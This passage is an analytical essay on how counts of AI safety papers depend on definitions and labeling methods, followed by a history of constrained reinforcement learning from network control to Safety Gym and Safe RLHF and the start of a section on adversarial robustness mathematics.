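Keyword searches are easy to run and check, but the phrases they match can have little to do with the definition of safety research. Juric and colleagues adjusted their searches until about 90 percent of the results they sampled were relevant. This means few of the papers they counted were irrelevant, but it doesn't measure how many relevant papers they missed. Their search for robustness research was "adversarial examples", so any paper containing that phrase counted as AI safety, whether or not its authors saw it that way. Their search for value alignment also required the word "ethics", which a technical paper on learning human preferences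 might never use. They left out research on verifying AI systems because no search phrase picked it out cleanly.

The choice of search terms can also determine what a review finds. The largest group of papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review deals with noise and outliers in data, a classic robustness topic, and *robust* was one of their three safety terms. A search for *deception* and *catastrophe* would have given a different picture of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read the papers and required a safety motive, which should have removed many purely statistical uses of "robust", but this screening could do little about papers the search had missed.

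Keyword searches can count many unrelated papers as safety research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 conference papers with a list of keywords for each field to measure how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. In a test on papers whose subject they already knew, the safety keywords caught 91 percent of the safety papers but also flagged 41 percent of papers on other subjects, perhaps partly because the list included general words such as "testing" and "validation". Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model to check every paper the keywords matched, which cut the set from 11,831 papers to 6,442.

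ETO trained its own classifier. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles, and their labels matched the staff's 75 percent of the time. The finished classifier had a precision of 73 percent, meaning that staff had also marked 73 percent of its picks as safety research. Its recall was 80 percent, meaning that it found 80 percent of the articles staff had marked as safety research. It would be hard to do much better when people applying the same definition disagree on about a quarter of the articles.

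Some of the rules ETO used to train the classifier took an article's publication year into account. This is a reasonable way to find papers in a young field, but it makes growth harder to measure. If the rules treated recent articles as more likely to be safety research, they caused some of the growth in the count.

The two narrow counts sort papers with language models, which handle context better than keywords do. They can distinguish AI alignment from "alignment" in the sense of lining up two medical images. But the models still need rules for borderline cases, and those rules determine how a great deal of research is classified. Silva and Oduro put robustness to attacks under reliability when the system is a narrow vision model, and under safety when it is a large language model or an agent. If a researcher published a defense for image classifiers and later adapted it to chatbots in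 a second paper, the first paper would count as reliability research and the second as safety research, even if the mathematics barely changed.

### Why the shares cannot be compared

The tracker's narrow definition yields a higher share (8.3 percent for 2026) than ETO's broad definition (2 percent), even though a broad definition should include more papers.

Timing is part of the explanation, because ETO's figure covers 2018 to 2023, before most of the growth. The tracker's figures for 2019 to 2023 add up to 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or about 0.9 percent. So the narrow definition does give the smaller share over nearly the same years.

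The two shares don't show that the broad definition takes in about twice as much research, because they are shares of different totals. If 45,000 articles are 2 percent of AI research, ETO's total must be around 2.25 million articles, about 40 times as many as the tracker covered. Much of that total is AI applied to other subjects. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine alone from 2019 to 2024, about a tenth of all English-language AI research. An article about detecting tumors in scans adds to the total but seldom counts as safety research, so such articles lower the safety share in ETO's count. Few of them appear at NeurIPS, so they have little effect on the share there.

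Growth figures can also mislead. In Silva and Oduro's corpus, the number of safety papers rose 38-fold while their share of accepted papers rose about 13-fold, because the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. A reader who sees only the 38-fold figure may mistake some of the whole field's growth for growth specific to safety research.

Even two editions of the same count can disagree. ETO found that 30 percent of its roughly 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500, had an American author. For 2019 to 2024, ETO now lists 11,829 American articles, or 21 percent, which implies a total of about 56,000. The total rose and the American number fell, although the two periods share five of their six years. ETO has since improved its data on where authors work, which probably explains most of the difference.

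### The same papers, classified twice

Silva and Oduro examined how the choice of definition affects which papers count as safety research by comparing their own labels with Roytburg and Miller's for the same papers. Roytburg and Miller use a broad definition that covers work on whether advanced AI systems are robust, reliable and behave as intended. Silva and Oduro matched titles by conference and year and found 4,317 papers that both pairs had classified.

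Silva and Oduro's first screen mostly matched Roytburg and Miller's labels for ethics papers, but not for safety papers. Roytburg and Miller called 2,091 papers ethics, and the screen put 81.1 percent of those under ethics too. They called 1,882 papers safety, and the screen divided those as follows.

| Class in Silva and Oduro's screen | Share of the 1,882 papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
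| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability and explainability | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

Silva and Oduro conclude that the scope of safety depends on how it is defined, and suggest that readers who prefer a broad definition can add the reliability class to the safety class. This works for the 583 reliability papers, since both pairs presumably saw the same research on robustness or uncertainty, and one pair counts it as safety.

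The two classes together account for only 58 percent of the papers. The largest group is the 604 papers that the screen classified as general machine learning, meaning that it detected no safety, ethics or reliability focus in them. Silva and Oduro say that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example. In that field, "safe" often describes a learning agent that avoids actions whose results it cannot predict well. The dispute over relabeling is about whether research on such agents belongs to AI safety, and here two careful classifications gave opposite answers.

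The figures probably overstate the agreement on safety. They come from the first screen, which was designed to include doubtful cases, and a second check removed 31 percent of the papers labeled as safety in that screen. If the matched papers were removed at the same rate, only about 19 percent of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers would pass both steps. The comparison also includes only papers that Roytburg and Miller kept, so it cannot show how many papers they excluded that Silva and Oduro counted as safety.

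### How far to trust the labels

Silva and Oduro tested their labels more thoroughly than the other counters did. They classified samples of papers again with a language model from a different company and compared the results, using Cohen's kappa as well as the plain rate of agreement. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

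The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety, with a kappa of 0.89. Agreement was weakest on the label that decides the final count. In this second step, a model classified the safety or ethics concern as a side note in the paper, one of its equal goals or its main goal, and Silva and Oduro removed the papers where it was a side note. The two models agreed 85 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Since 77 percent of papers passed, two models that each passed most papers would often have agreed by chance. The kappa formula puts chance agreement at about 72 percent, which implies that the second model passed around nine papers in ten and would have produced a larger count. A different correction for chance, less sensitive to lopsided labels, gives 0.79.

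One of the two authors then labeled the cases where the models disagreed. The author agreed with the main model in 29 of 34 cases about removing side notes, but in only 12 of 30 cases from the first screen, where every error was a paper that the main model should have dropped. These labels are useful evidence, but they come from one person with a stake in the study, and they cannot reveal mistakes that both models made.

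The doubtful label affects the growth figure more than Silva and Oduro suggest. The safety share before the second step is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher every year than the share after it, but follows the same path, which they take to show that the trend is real. The trend is real, since the share rises by about six points either way. But before the second step, the share grows only three- or fourfold, from roughly 2 to 2.5 percent in 2020 to about 8 percent in 2025. The 13-fold figure depends on the second step, which reduced the 2020 share by a much larger proportion than the 2025 share. Silva and Oduro read this difference as a sign that safety papers became more committed to safety, and that may be right, but it depends on their least reliable label.

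The tracker's figures are close to Silva and Oduro's, but they are weak confirmation because the two methods are so similar. The tracker has safety at 1.5 percent in 2023, 4.2 percent in 2024 and 6.1 percent in 2025, against 1.5, 4.0 and 6.4 percent in Silva and Oduro's count. About 59 percent of Silva and Oduro's papers come from the tracker's three conferences, both counts sort papers into nearly the same four classes, and both use language models from the company DeepSeek, so they would share many of their mistakes. The tracker's makers published the model's reasons for every label, so anyone can look up a paper and dispute its label, but their summary gives no error rate.

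Roytburg and Miller report that two people who checked 120 of their language model's decisions agreed on 111 of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. But 111 out of 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure seems to be the plain rate of agreement, and the kappa was probably lower.

### What the narrow category contains

Safety makes up 6.4 percent of papers at leading conferences. Three subjects account for 72 percent of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count: interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, or attacking a model on purpose to find out how it can fail (422); and training models to behave as people want (398). Someone who hears only the 6.4 percent figure may instead picture researchers working on how to keep control of dangerous machines.

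Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, aimed directly at catastrophic dangers: 14 on models that scheme or deceive, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on control and one on biological risk.

More than 28 papers may have been written with catastrophe in mind, because a paper that studies a model's inner workings in order to catch deception is counted under interpretability. The corpus also omits workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the research on control and dangerous capabilities appears. Interpretability is the largest subject partly because Silva and Oduro's instructions classify research as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent or reason, even if the models are toys. Research on toy models done out of curiosity could therefore be counted as safety research.

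Whether alignment training counts as safety research is also open to dispute. Silva and Oduro count it as nearly a fifth of the field, but *A genealogy of AI safety* treats training on human feedback as no longer a safety topic.

The two narrow counts have similar totals but differ by category. The tracker lists 298 papers under adversarial robustness, while Silva and Oduro list 127, although they looked at more than three times as many conferences. Some of the gap comes from the different years the counts cover, and some must come from how they treat attacks on older kinds of model.

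The mix of subjects also changed over time. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted that were about understanding models fell from 56 to 33 percent, while the share about attacking, defending, restricting and testing models rose from 18 to 60 percent. The share on the mathematical theory of idealized agents fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent because the total grew from 34 papers to 1,282. The number of theory papers stayed about the same, at six in 2020 and seven or eight in 2025.

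### Who writes the additional papers

To find out who was behind the growth, the tracker's makers also searched the first pages and acknowledgments of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. They had a language model check each match. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers were linked to at least one name on the list.

Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Counting only the organization that led each paper changes the order, with 48 for MATS, a fellowship program for new alignment researchers, 46 for Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and 42 for Google DeepMind. The makers warn that their method favored Mila over the companies by crediting it with some papers its members had only mentored or helped to write.

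The share of safety papers with a link to the list has about halved, even though the number of linked papers keeps growing. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the makers could retrieve had a link, or 16 percent. In earlier years combined, roughly 450 of about 1,350 had one, or a third. The 2019 share was five of nine, but with so few papers, one more or less would move it by 11 points.

Missed affiliations do not explain the drop. The makers think they overlooked about 10 percent of them, and including these would raise the 2026 figure by only a point or two. An outdated list of organizations might explain more. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 24 safety organizations founded in 2024 alone, and papers from any that the list omits would be counted as the work of outsiders.

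Even if most of the new papers do come from outside the established safety organizations, that could have several causes. Researchers may have continued their old work and relabeled it as safety. Newcomers, such as students whose first project was on language models, may have written the papers. Or established researchers may have taken up new problems.

The tracker's makers applied one definition of safety research to every year, so the growth is unlikely to come from a widening definition. But their language model was given only titles and abstracts, so an author could get an otherwise unchanged paper counted as safety research by adding a sentence about the risks of advanced AI to its abstract.

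The shift in subjects is some evidence that the work itself changed. Red-teaming and safeguards research grew after companies released chatbots to the public, which gave researchers new systems to attack and protect. Even here, changed work and relabeling overlap. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2025 has changed what they study, may have kept the same method, and has moved from reliability to safety under Silva and Oduro's rules. Whether this is relabeling depends on how much of the research had to change along with its target.

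Many people in computer science who look new in one database have earlier publications in another. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) examines people who posted their first computer science paper to a large preprint server in 2024. Among those who had no earlier paper on the server and whose records could be matched, over two-fifths already had publications in a standard computer science bibliography. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that authors in five areas of AI mostly keep a stable mix of topics from one period to the next. If safety authors are similar, sudden changes of subject should be uncommon, which would somewhat favor newcomers and relabeling as explanations. Neither study looks at safety researchers separately.

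Telling these explanations apart would require following the same authors over time, as researchers have done for related questions. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracks where each member of a fixed group of language-processing researchers publishes from year to year, and compares junior with senior authors. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) labels authors by their main area of computer science in each year, which separates people who move into AI from people who start there. Roytburg and Miller have data on thousands of safety and ethics authors, but they used it to map who writes with whom, with all the years combined.

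No published study appears to have followed safety authors in this way. Researchers could start with people who published on robustness or constrained learning before 2020 and collect everything they have written since. They would need to compare the methods and experiments across those papers separately from the abstracts. An author whose abstracts began to mention safety would be relabeling only if the experiments stayed the same. If few of the early authors had written recent safety papers, most of the growth would have come from other people.

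## Constrained optimization as safe reinforcement learning

A single method is easier to follow over the years than thousands of authors. Engineers used one short piece of mathematics, which they called constrained decision processes, to manage communication networks. Machine learning researchers later used it to steer simulated robots and train chatbots, mostly under the name safe reinforcement learning. Comparing the equations, cost functions and results at each step gives a fair idea of how much changed besides the name.

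### A limit on the average

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts again and again. In each state the agent chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to another state with some probability. Its policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses, and J_R(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost with its own average, J_C(π), and a limit, d:

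maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. It combines reward and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The agent looks for a policy that makes L large, while a second rule adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a small step size. The Lagrange multiplier rises if the average cost exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, if the cost is under the limit.

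Suppose a delivery robot has two policies, and its average cost per run must not exceed 2. The fast policy earns a reward of 10 per run at a cost of 4, and the slow one earns 6 at a cost of 1. Always driving fast breaks the limit and always driving slowly uses only half of it, so the robot can do better by choosing between the policies at random before each run. If it drives fast with probability *p*, its average cost is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which reaches 2 when *p* is 1/3. The average reward is then 10 × 1/3 + 6 × 2/3, or about 7.33, the most that any mix within the limit can earn.

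The two policies are equally attractive when 10 − 4λ = 6 − λ, which gives λ = 4/3. This is also how much the owner would gain if the limit were raised by one. Raising it from 2 to 3 would let the robot drive fast two times in three and earn 8.67, which is 4/3 more.

An algorithm can find the mix of fast and slow runs without solving these equations. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and the step size is one half. The robot drives fast, exceeds the cost limit by 2, and the multiplier rises to 1. A fast run is now worth 6 (its reward minus the multiplier times its cost) and a slow one 5, so the robot drives fast again and the multiplier rises to 2. This reduces the value of a fast run to 2 and a slow one to 4, so the robot slows down. The multiplier falls to 1.5 and, after another slow run, to 1. From then on the robot repeats a cycle of one fast run and two slow ones. A multiplier fixed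 in advance would not produce this mix, because the robot would always drive fast if it were below 4/3 and always slowly if it were above.

But one run in three still has a cost of 4, twice the limit. If the cost is liters of fuel, this hardly matters, because the slow runs use less fuel and make up for the fast ones. If the cost is injuries, the mathematics is the same, but the slow runs don't help anyone hurt in a fast one. An owner who wanted every run to stay within the limit would have to use only the slow policy and accept a reward of 6.

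### From networks to safe agents

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) considers a controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few lost messages and high throughput. It shows how to reduce a constrained Markov decision process to a linear program, a kind of optimization problem for which good general methods exist. This assumes that the planner knows how likely each action is to lead to each state. The planner can then calculate, before the system runs, a policy that stays within the limits on average.

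Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* explained why networks needed such limits. Older networks carried one kind of traffic, such as telephone calls or television, while newer ones carried voice, video and data together, each with different needs. Some newer networks also promised customers that delays and losses would stay within stated bounds for a whole session. Operators therefore had to decide when to turn away a new call. Exceeding a limit usually resulted in a poor connection rather than an injury.

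Operations researchers also studied stricter limits. In *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, Piunovskiy (2006) required a loss to stay below a given value with probability one, not merely on average. He showed that this problem can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process, and gave the control of a queue as an example. So operations researchers already had a stronger guarantee for at least some problems, but did not call it "safe".

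The word "safe" came from researchers in reinforcement learning. Hans and colleagues published "Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning" in 2008. García and Fernández then named the subfield and gave it a taxonomy in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015). They defined safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize expected reward in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, during training or use. Because reasonable performance is enough, research can meet this definition without involving physical danger.

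Much of the research García and Fernández surveyed did not involve physical danger. It included work from 1972 on decision makers who dislike variable returns, studies of investment portfolios, and a system that New York State's tax department used to collect debts, whose constraints were legal rules, business needs and available staff. Their own *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* had tested a method on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. They acknowledged that risk in this literature need not be physical, and that some of the methods were not designed for risky tasks.

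The survey divided the subfield into work that changes what the agent tries to maximize and work that changes how the agent explores, for instance by letting a teacher advise it. It placed CMDPs in the first group, alongside planning for the worst case, penalizing risk, and measures borrowed from finance. The survey gave this older work only a new name, but it could still influence later research because a newcomer could now find helicopter control and portfolio theory in one place.

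García and Fernández also criticized constraints, writing that a good limit is hard to choose and that constrained methods do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. They added that treating risk as returns or variances crossing a threshold is unsuitable for most risky domains. Their survey established the name "safe reinforcement learning" and also contained the main objection to applying that name to CMDPs.

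### Safety Gym

Safe exploration was one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Three years later Dario Amodei, one of the agenda's lead authors, helped build a test for safe exploration at OpenAI. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers adopt constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the problem. They also released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for measuring progress.

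The argument for treating constrained optimization as safe reinforcement learning started from engineering practice, in which making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. A designer who combines hazards and goals in a single reward has to guess the right penalty. The agent behaves dangerously if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, illustrated this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With constraints, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

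Safety Gym has three robots: a point that moves on a plane, a small car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. Each must reach a series of places, press buttons or push a box. The obstacles include dangerous areas on the floor, fixed pillars, moving objects and fragile vases, which recall the vase in the 2016 agenda. Nine environments have no constraints, and 18 have constraints at two levels of difficulty. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorizing one route.

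In every constrained environment, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, regardless of which object it touches. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average total cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. They tested two standard algorithms that ignore costs, PPO and TRPO, Lagrangian versions of both, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a newer method that recalculates the penalty at every update. They trained each algorithm three times per environment. The table gives averages over the 18 constrained environments, with the results of ordinary PPO set to 1.

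| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Rate of unsafe steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian versions nearly met the limit, but gave up at least two thirds of the reward to do so. Doggo did worst. It learned to walk and earn high rewards when it could ignore costs, but earned almost nothing under the limit. CPO exceeded the limit in virtually every environment, which contradicted an earlier paper whose first author, Joshua Achiam, also helped create Safety Gym. Testing on a shared benchmark revealed a weakness that CPO's designers had missed, and showed that the older Lagrangian technique kept closer to the limit.

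The last column of the table is Safety Gym's clearest addition to the older mathematics. Altman's planner could work out a policy before using it, whereas a learning agent causes harm while it learns. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended recording unsafe events throughout training, not only at the end. A robot that only just met their limit throughout 10 million training steps would still do something unsafe on 250,000 of them. Ray and colleagues pointed out that standard algorithms of this type have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. This does no harm in a simulator, but they studied the problem because they expected training to move into the real world.

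People who worried about more advanced AI objected that constraints only move the alignment problem elsewhere, because whoever writes the cost function can make mistakes in it, just as with a reward function. Ray and colleagues replied that developers could learn costs from human judgments, as they already did with rewards. They also conjectured that a learned cost would transfer better between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. They had not tested this and recommended it for future research.

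### A learned score for harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Peking University, applied that combination to language models. It started from a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model that refuses every request, for example, is harmless but unhelpful. When developers ask people only which of two answers they prefer, each person has to weigh help against harm without being told how.

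Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was less harmful. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a full answer would be more helpful and a refusal less harmful. The crowdworkers also labeled each answer safe or unsafe, and it counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Separating the questions made people somewhat more consistent. They agreed with one another 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

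From these judgments the group trained two models. One predicts how helpful an answer is, and its score serves as the reward. The other, the cost model, gives each answer a harm score, C, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The language model's policy is its way of choosing an answer to a prompt. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint so that it covered every answer:

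C(answer, prompt) ≤ 0 for all prompts and answers

They then explained that it is hard to guarantee this with reinforcement learning, and replaced it with a limit on the average score:

average of C + d ≤ 0

In this version, d is a safety margin, so the average score must be −d or lower. As in the delivery example, the constraint now applies to the average instead of to every case.

The training procedure keeps a running average of the harm score and uses it to adjust λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. It uses a similar procedure, with the update rule ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α·λₖ·J_C, where α is a step size and J_C is the left side of the averaged constraint. Updating the logarithm keeps λ above zero. Otherwise the rule works like the one for the delivery robot, in that too much harm raises λ and so increases the penalty for harm.

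The algorithm, a Lagrangian version of PPO, also came from robotics. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) cites the Safety Gym paper for it. *BeaverTails* (2023), which supplied the method for labeling answers, had already applied the algorithm to a language model.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. Human judges also put the final model 364 points above the original for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness on the Elo scale, a rating system from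 chess that turns wins and losses into points.

The constraint doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the attacks and the new data from each round must also have helped. Two comparisons isolate parts of the method. When the group trained the model on single overall preferences instead, it became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less. When they fixed λ in advance, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100, the extreme values improved one goal but harmed the other, and the middle values did less well than an adjustable λ. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. The prompts were the group's own and covered only single questions, not longer conversations.

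The cost model also made mistakes. In the last round, its ranking of two answers by harm matched people's 74 percent of the time, and its safe or unsafe label matched theirs 86 percent of the time. It therefore mislabeled about one answer in seven, while crowdworkers found only about one in forty of the final model's answers harmful. An average of such scores can be useful for training, but it is a poor basis for certifying that a model is safe.

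### Stronger guarantees after 2025

Most later work kept the learned harm score and tried to improve how researchers use it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the problem as maximizing reward with average cost at or below d, but its own method uses a fixed penalty. It cites Altman's book for the formulation, which explicitly connects the work on chatbots to the earlier work on networks. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) tries to train with less computation, since Safe RLHF needs separate models for reward, cost and language. Its proof that training converges on a solution doesn't establish that the solution is harmless. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model is writing its answer.

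Two other papers change the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets its limit, and aims for one that holds with high probability. With this assurance, the delivery robot would be unlikely to drive fast more than one time in three, but it could still drive fast one time in three, because that is within the limit.

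*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that an average misses rare catastrophes. Its method instead compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The new model must satisfy first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that it is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of cost. If the slow policy is the reference, the robot's mix fails, because its cost exceeds 2 one time in three and the slow policy's never does. The same mix passes if the fast policy is the reference, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how good the reference is. In practice, the method trains the model toward an approximation of this condition.

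These methods don't help if the cost scores are wrong. Safe RLHF's cost model builds on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning comparisons into scores. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) argues that when most costs are small and a few are enormous, scores learned this way can be too evenly spread and too low on average. The agent then appears to stay within a limit that it is actually exceeding. Safe RLHF adds safety labels to the comparisons, which may reduce the problem, but the labels don't record how bad the worst answers are.

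The table sums up what changed at each step.

| Step | Name | Cost signal | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 1999 | Constrained Markov decision process | Delay, losses and similar quantities | Average within the limit, calculated in advance |
| García and Fernández, 2015 | Safe reinforcement learning | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Ray and colleagues, 2019 | Constrained reinforcement learning for safe exploration | 1 for each unsafe step | Average close to the limit in tests |
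| Dai and colleagues, 2023 | Safe RLHF | Harm score learned from people's judgments | Training toward a limit on the average score |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, 2025 | Safe RLHF with high-confidence constraints | Learned harm score | High probability of meeting the limit |
| *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, 2026 | Safe RLHF with stochastic dominance | Learned harm score | Costs no worse than a reference model's at any level, approximately |

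The guarantee became weaker between 1999 and 2023 even though the names became more reassuring, so a reader who went by the names alone would have guessed that it had become stronger. Altman's planner was given the probabilities and the costs. Safety Gym's agents were given neither in advance, though the simulator reported every cost correctly. In Safe RLHF, even the costs were estimates. This is not a criticism of the researchers, because the problems had become much harder.

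### Whether the name fits

There is a good case that the label directed effort toward something neglected. Most successes in reinforcement learning had come from simulators, where crashes do no damage, so researchers had little reason to count them. Before Safety Gym, papers on safe exploration used different environments and measures, which made methods hard to compare. Safety Gym gave researchers a common test, and a later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), built on it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who picked examples by citation count, chose the Safety Gym paper as one of two to represent work on unsafe exploration. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the growing demand for safe algorithms to uses like driving and robotics, and describes the research as still at an early stage, although safe control has a long history.

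Nobody can say what would have happened under a plainer name, and researchers might have built the same benchmark as a "Constraint Gym". But OpenAI built it to measure safety, and hoped that governments might one day use such measurements in standards. That motive changed the work by leading to an experiment that recorded something new, the harm done during training. Concern with safety also changed the work of Dai and colleagues, who collected judgments about harm that no network engineer would have needed.

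The case against the label is that some readers will expect a stronger guarantee than these methods provide. "Safe" already had a meaning in control engineering. *AI Development for the Public Interest* describes a tradition, shaped by aerospace, in which engineers combine mathematical guarantees with physical backups. A self-driving car changing lanes might follow a plan based on how people usually drive, and switch to a verified safe maneuver if another driver does something unexpected. Readers who know this tradition will expect a safe agent to avoid certain situations altogether, which a limit on average cost does not ensure.

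Defenders of CMDPs can reply that the strength of a limit on average cost depends on how the cost is defined. If a run costs 1 when somebody dies and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of a death, which a regulator might want to limit. With other costs, a limit on the average still restricts how often high-cost runs can occur, as long as no cost is negative. If the average is 2, for example, no more than half of the runs can cost 4 or more. Ray and colleagues also listed stricter constraints that fit the same framework, such as a cap on the probability of a very costly run, or a separate limit for every state.

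This reply works for Safety Gym but much less well for Safe RLHF, where harmless answers have negative scores. If 99 of 100 answers are slightly harmful, scoring 0.01 each, and the last scores −1, the average is just below zero, and the model satisfies the constraint when there is no safety margin. A margin makes such cases harder to produce, but the constraint still limits the average score, not the number of harmful answers.

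The label also covers work with no connection to harm. Silva and Oduro's classification of conservative reinforcement learning as general machine learning seems odd for Safety Gym but right for an investment portfolio. The important details are the cost function the researchers chose and how they checked the result. The best evidence that Safe RLHF made its model less harmful is the 2.45 percent figure, which came from people reading the model's answers, not from the constraint.

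## Robustness as a safety problem

The standard mathematics of adversarial robustness represents an attacker but not harm. A constrained decision process can represent harm, because whoever writes the cost function can include injuries in it. Whether work on adversarial robustness belongs to AI safety therefore depends on what researchers do with the mathematics.

### An attacker inside the training objective

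A machine learning model usually learns by making its average loss small. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is on one example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added an attacker to this procedure:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, x for an input, y for the correct answer, δ for a change to the input, and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker picks the change in S that makes the loss largest, and the trainer picks the θ that keeps this worst loss small on average. Mądry and colleagues trace the formula back to the statistician Abraham Wald and the field of robust optimization.

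Most researchers let S contain every change up to a fixed size, ε. Under the most common measure of size, written ℓ∞, no single number in the input (no pixel value, for an image) may change by more than ε. Other measures limit the total distance or how many of the numbers change, and researchers call the whole family ℓp. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) gives a related definition for a single input x, under which a model is ε-locally robust at x if it gives the same answer for every input within ε of x. The answer doesn't have to be right, so a model that gives the same answer to every input is locally robust everywhere.

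Suppose a model has three inputs with weights (2, −1, 1) and answers yes when the weighted sum is above zero. For the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.2), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the answer is yes. If an attacker can change each input by at most 0.2, the best attack lowers the two inputs with positive weights and raises the other. This gives (0.1, 0.3, 0) and a score of −0.1, which flips the answer to no. The score falls by 0.8, which is the 0.2 limit multiplied by 4, the sum of the weights' absolute values. An attacker with a limit below 0.175 could not flip the answer.

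If each input moved up or down by 0.2 at random, only one of the eight combinations would flip the answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the gap between random changes and a deliberate attack widens as inputs are added. An attacker who can change each of *n* inputs by up to ε can move the score by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. For a thousand inputs with weights of size 1 and a limit of 0.01, that comes to 10, whereas random changes of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.3. An image can have many thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a wrong answer.

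The arithmetic is exact only for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in a nearly linear way. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found substantial nonlinearity even very close to an input, and more of it in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The attacks work on deep networks anyway, and researchers still disagree about why.

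None of this refers to harm. The calculation would be the same whether the three inputs were measurements of a tumor or counts of words in a film review.

### Two neighboring problems

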